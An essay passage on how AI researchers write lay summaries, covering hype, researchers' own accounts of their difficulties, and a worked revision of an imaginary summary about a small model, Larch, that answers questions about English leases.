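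Wilson implies that more numbers don't always make a summary better, citing Hudson and Franklin's observation that performance figures put the public off when researchers use them to describe explainable AI, the study of how to make a system's decisions understandable. In the German trials of psychology summaries, though, a number next to a verbal explanation did no measurable harm.

There is no evidence offered with any of this advice that following it makes texts more accurate. In British health research, years of official guidance on plain language did little to improve summaries. Guidance on reporting limits could fail in the same way unless the form has a box for them.

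### What researchers say gets in the way

Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 108 researchers for *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*. They explored the difficulties of dealing with hype, conveying technical knowledge and coping with the pressure to publish.

The University of Notre Dame, whose technology ethics lab funded the project with IBM money, gave a fuller account in 2024. Researchers said that moving from one conference deadline to the next led them to publish less polished papers with more errors. They struggled to be both accurate and accessible, and people from other fields misunderstood them because some terms had different meanings in those fields. They also complained that news coverage feeds both inflated hopes and unrealistic fears, and that films like *The Terminator* contribute.

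These are researchers' own accounts, and people tend to notice other people's hype more easily than their own. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit suggests that about half of the abstracts reporting tests of language models leave out the scope of the result before any journalist has seen it.

Still, good advice may not be enough, partly because researchers face deadlines. ICML asks authors for a lay summary when they are probably already working on their next paper, and spending an extra hour explaining the limits of their work brings them no obvious reward. Wilson also concedes that one careful researcher is unlikely to change how the public sees the whole field. A researcher who leaves out "best" while everyone else keeps it may just look less successful, which is an argument for a rule that applies to every author at a conference.

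### A summary, revised

Suppose that some researchers have a new training method for a language model that answers questions about rental contracts. The method, the model and the figures here are imaginary. Following ICML's formula, they might write:

> Many tenants sign leases they don't understand. We developed a new way to train AI to read legal documents. Our method makes AI much better at answering questions about leases and outperforms existing approaches. This will help tenants know their rights and avoid costly disputes.

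This is 45 words long and very easy to read. It would also fit almost any result, from a tiny improvement in one weak model to a program that can replace a lawyer. A more accurate version might be:

> Many tenants sign leases they don't understand. We developed a new way to train AI to read legal documents and tested it on Larch, a small language model. With our method, Larch answered 81% of 500 questions about leases correctly, compared with 76% after standard training. All the leases came from England, so we don't know how Larch would do elsewhere. Our method could help tenants know their rights and avoid costly disputes.

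The second version has 73 words, or 28 more.

| Change | Extra words | What a reader can now judge |
|---|---|---|
| Names the system and calls it small | 9 | Whether the result concerns the AI they use, and whether it is out of date |
| Gives the score instead of "much better" | 1 | Whether to rely on it: Larch got 95 of the 500 questions wrong |
| Gives the comparison instead of "outperforming existing approaches" | 3 | How much the method helped: 25 more correct answers |
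| States where the leases came from | 15 | Whether the result applies to their own lease |
| Changes "will" to "could" | 0 | That the benefit to tenants is a hope |

Besides the size of the improvement, the comparison shows that the researchers had only beaten the same model with ordinary training. The phrase "existing approaches" had suggested that they beat every rival. A larger model might have scored 90% without the new method.

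Including the number of questions helps readers who know some statistics. If the two sets of answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about five points either way, as large as the difference itself. Both versions of Larch answered the same questions, so the true margin is probably smaller, but a scientist from another field could still see that the result isn't overwhelming. Other readers can skip the number and still follow the summary.

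The limit takes up more than half of the extra words. The researchers could state it in one extra word by writing "500 questions about English leases", and it would still be there if someone quoted the sentence alone. But many readers would not notice that "English" restricts the result, so the longer version is worth the space.

The revised summary is less exciting. Bott's experiments mostly added a caveat to a story without changing its main claim, so they can't show how readers would react to the removal of "much better". Adams's trial is more relevant because it softened the claims themselves, and it found no measurable loss of coverage, but it studied health news rather than AI research.

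Even from the second version, a tenant can't tell whether 81% is good. To show whether it is, the researchers would need to give a housing lawyer's score on the same 500 questions, and they would have 127 words left for it.
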